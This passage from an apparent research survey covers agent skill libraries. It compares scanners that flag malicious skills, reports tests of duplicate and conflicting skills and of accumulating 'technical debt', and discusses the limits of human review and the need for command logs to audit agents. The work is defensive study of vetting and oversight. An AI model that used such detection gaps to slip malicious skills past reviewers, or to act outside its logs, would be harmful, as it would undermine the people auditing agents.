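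| Scanner | Malicious skills found (%) | Harmless skills flagged (%) | Found, of 157 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKILLLITE | 73.7 | 4.8 | 116 | about 4,700 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 87.3 | 16.7 | 137 | about 16,400 |
| Skill-Vetter | 89.2 | 23.8 | 140 | about 23,400 |
| SkillWard | 7.1 | 0.3 | 11 | about 300 |

Only about one in 42 of the skills SKILLLITE flagged would be malicious. People would still have to read only about 4,800 skills instead of 98,380, but the scanner would miss 41 malicious ones. The false-alarm estimates assume that the 299 harmless skills resemble the rest of the collection. Ou and colleagues ran the competing scanners on the same small model where they could, so those scanners might do better with a stronger one.

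When Ou and colleagues removed SKILLLITE's check of each skill against its stated purpose, the share of malicious skills that the scanner missed on one of the large test sets rose from 3.9% to 70.8%. But a skill written in good faith can pass this check and still give bad advice, or cause harm in a situation its writer didn't expect. The scanner also reads the files without running them, so it can't detect danger that appears only during use.

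### Skills that interfere with one another

Skills that work well separately can still confuse an agent when they share a library. In *SkillSeam*, Kang (2026) tested six rules for organising a library by breaking each one and measuring what changed. Four tests used the same library of 16 skills, and the faults from each test carried over to the next. The tests of duplicate skills and overlapping responsibilities used separate libraries of two skills.

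| Fault added to the collection | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rarely needed details moved into the main instructions | 60% more skill text loaded |
| A broken reference | 64% more text processed in total |
| A duplicate skill under another name | Duplicate chosen over the original: 0 → 15 of 32 tasks |
| Two skills responsible for the same operations | Agent reports a conflict: 0 → 14 of 16 checks |
| Vague descriptions instead of clear conditions for use | Conflicting choices of skill: 3 → 30 of 32 tasks |
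| One skill wrongly merged and another wrongly split | Correct results: 91% → 78% |

The vague descriptions greatly changed how the agent chose skills, as expected if it decides what to load from the descriptions alone. But the agent completed only about one fewer task out of 32, so a team that checked only whether tasks succeeded would probably have missed the problem.

The duplicate skill made the agent harder to predict. Kang wrote 16 pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, such as recording an expense and logging a purchase. With the duplicate in the library, the wording changed which skill the agent chose in eight of the pairs, so reading both skills and understanding the request was not enough to predict which one it would use.

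These tests used conditions likely to expose faults. When two skills had overlapping responsibilities, the agent reported a conflict in 14 of the 16 checks where it was asked about one, but it chose the wrong skill in only three of 32 ordinary tasks. The fall from 91% to 78% is a difference of four tasks and may be due to chance. Each test used one model and one random seed, and the rules come from Kang's own guide to organising skills.

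Other faults build up as people add, copy and change skills. Song and colleagues call them skill technical debt, after the software term for flaws that make later work harder. They added six types of these faults to a collection of 229 real skills: duplicates, outdated copies, missing checks, missing outputs, mismatched formats and overly specialised skills. As the library grew from 200 skills to 2,000, the share of faulty skills rose from 15% to 90%.

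The faults lowered success rates less than one might expect. The rate fell from 43.4% to 35.9% for an agent that found skills by text search, and only from 51.0% to 49.4% for one whose language model ranked the skills. Song and colleagues' planner stayed at about 80%. This lead is inflated because the other agents had to work out details such as which object to use. When they were given those details in a separate test with 200 skills, the planner's lead over the best of them shrank from 28.5 percentage points to 8.9.

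Song and colleagues also wrote a maintenance program that merges duplicates, repairs failing skills, adds missing checks and retires skills that are rarely useful. Cleaning a 200-skill library with it raised the success rates of seven other agents by 0 to 2.9 points. These results aren't comparable with Skill1's on the same simulation, because Song and colleagues counted a task as a success only if the agent's plan exactly matched a reference plan.

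The maintenance program can process 2,000 skills in less than a second, and every skill it rewrites needs a new review. Freezing the library keeps the old reviews valid, but the skills may stop working when the software or websites they depend on change. In a compromise, the program proposes changes and a person approves them, which is practical only if there are few enough changes to read.

### Libraries too large to read

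*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is far beyond that point, with a library of 216,938 skills. An automated system wrote 114,565 of them from scientific papers, websites and other technical sources, and the rest come from ClawHub and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. At five minutes per skill, one person working 40 hours a week would need almost nine years to read them all. Checking every pair for duplicates and conflicts like those in Kang's tests would take about 23.5 billion comparisons.

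Sha and colleagues call human review "effective but unscalable" and use automatic checks instead. GPT-5.2 rates the quality of each skill their system writes on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average is 3.91. They describe these scores as an internal check, not external validation. Each claim in a skill must also match an exact quotation from its source. This makes the skill easier for a person to check, but it doesn't guarantee that the advice suits the task. The 102,373 skills from GitHub and ClawHub did not go through this system and have separate scores.

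The library comes in 24 parts, most of them covering one technical subject or one journal, so a team could select a few skills and read those carefully instead of installing everything. Kang's results suggest that this might reduce performance very little. Agents with well-organised collections of 4, 16 and 64 skills completed 91%, 92% and 91% of the test tasks, compared with 40% for an agent without skills. Li reports that simple search methods can become less effective at finding the right skill as a library grows.

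Skill1's results are less favourable to small libraries. SkillRL, whose library grew to only 83 skills, succeeded in 89.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 97.5% for Skill1, which had 5,000 skills. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to SkillRL's nearly static library, but the methods also differ in how they train the agent to choose skills, so library size may explain only part of it.

Reading an entire skill library is not enough to review an agent with a command line, because the agent may load a skill and then depart from it, or do the whole task without one. A log of the skills it loaded shows which advice it received, but an investigator also needs a record of the commands it ran. If an agent can call only a fixed set of functions, the log of those calls, with their settings and results, records everything it did.
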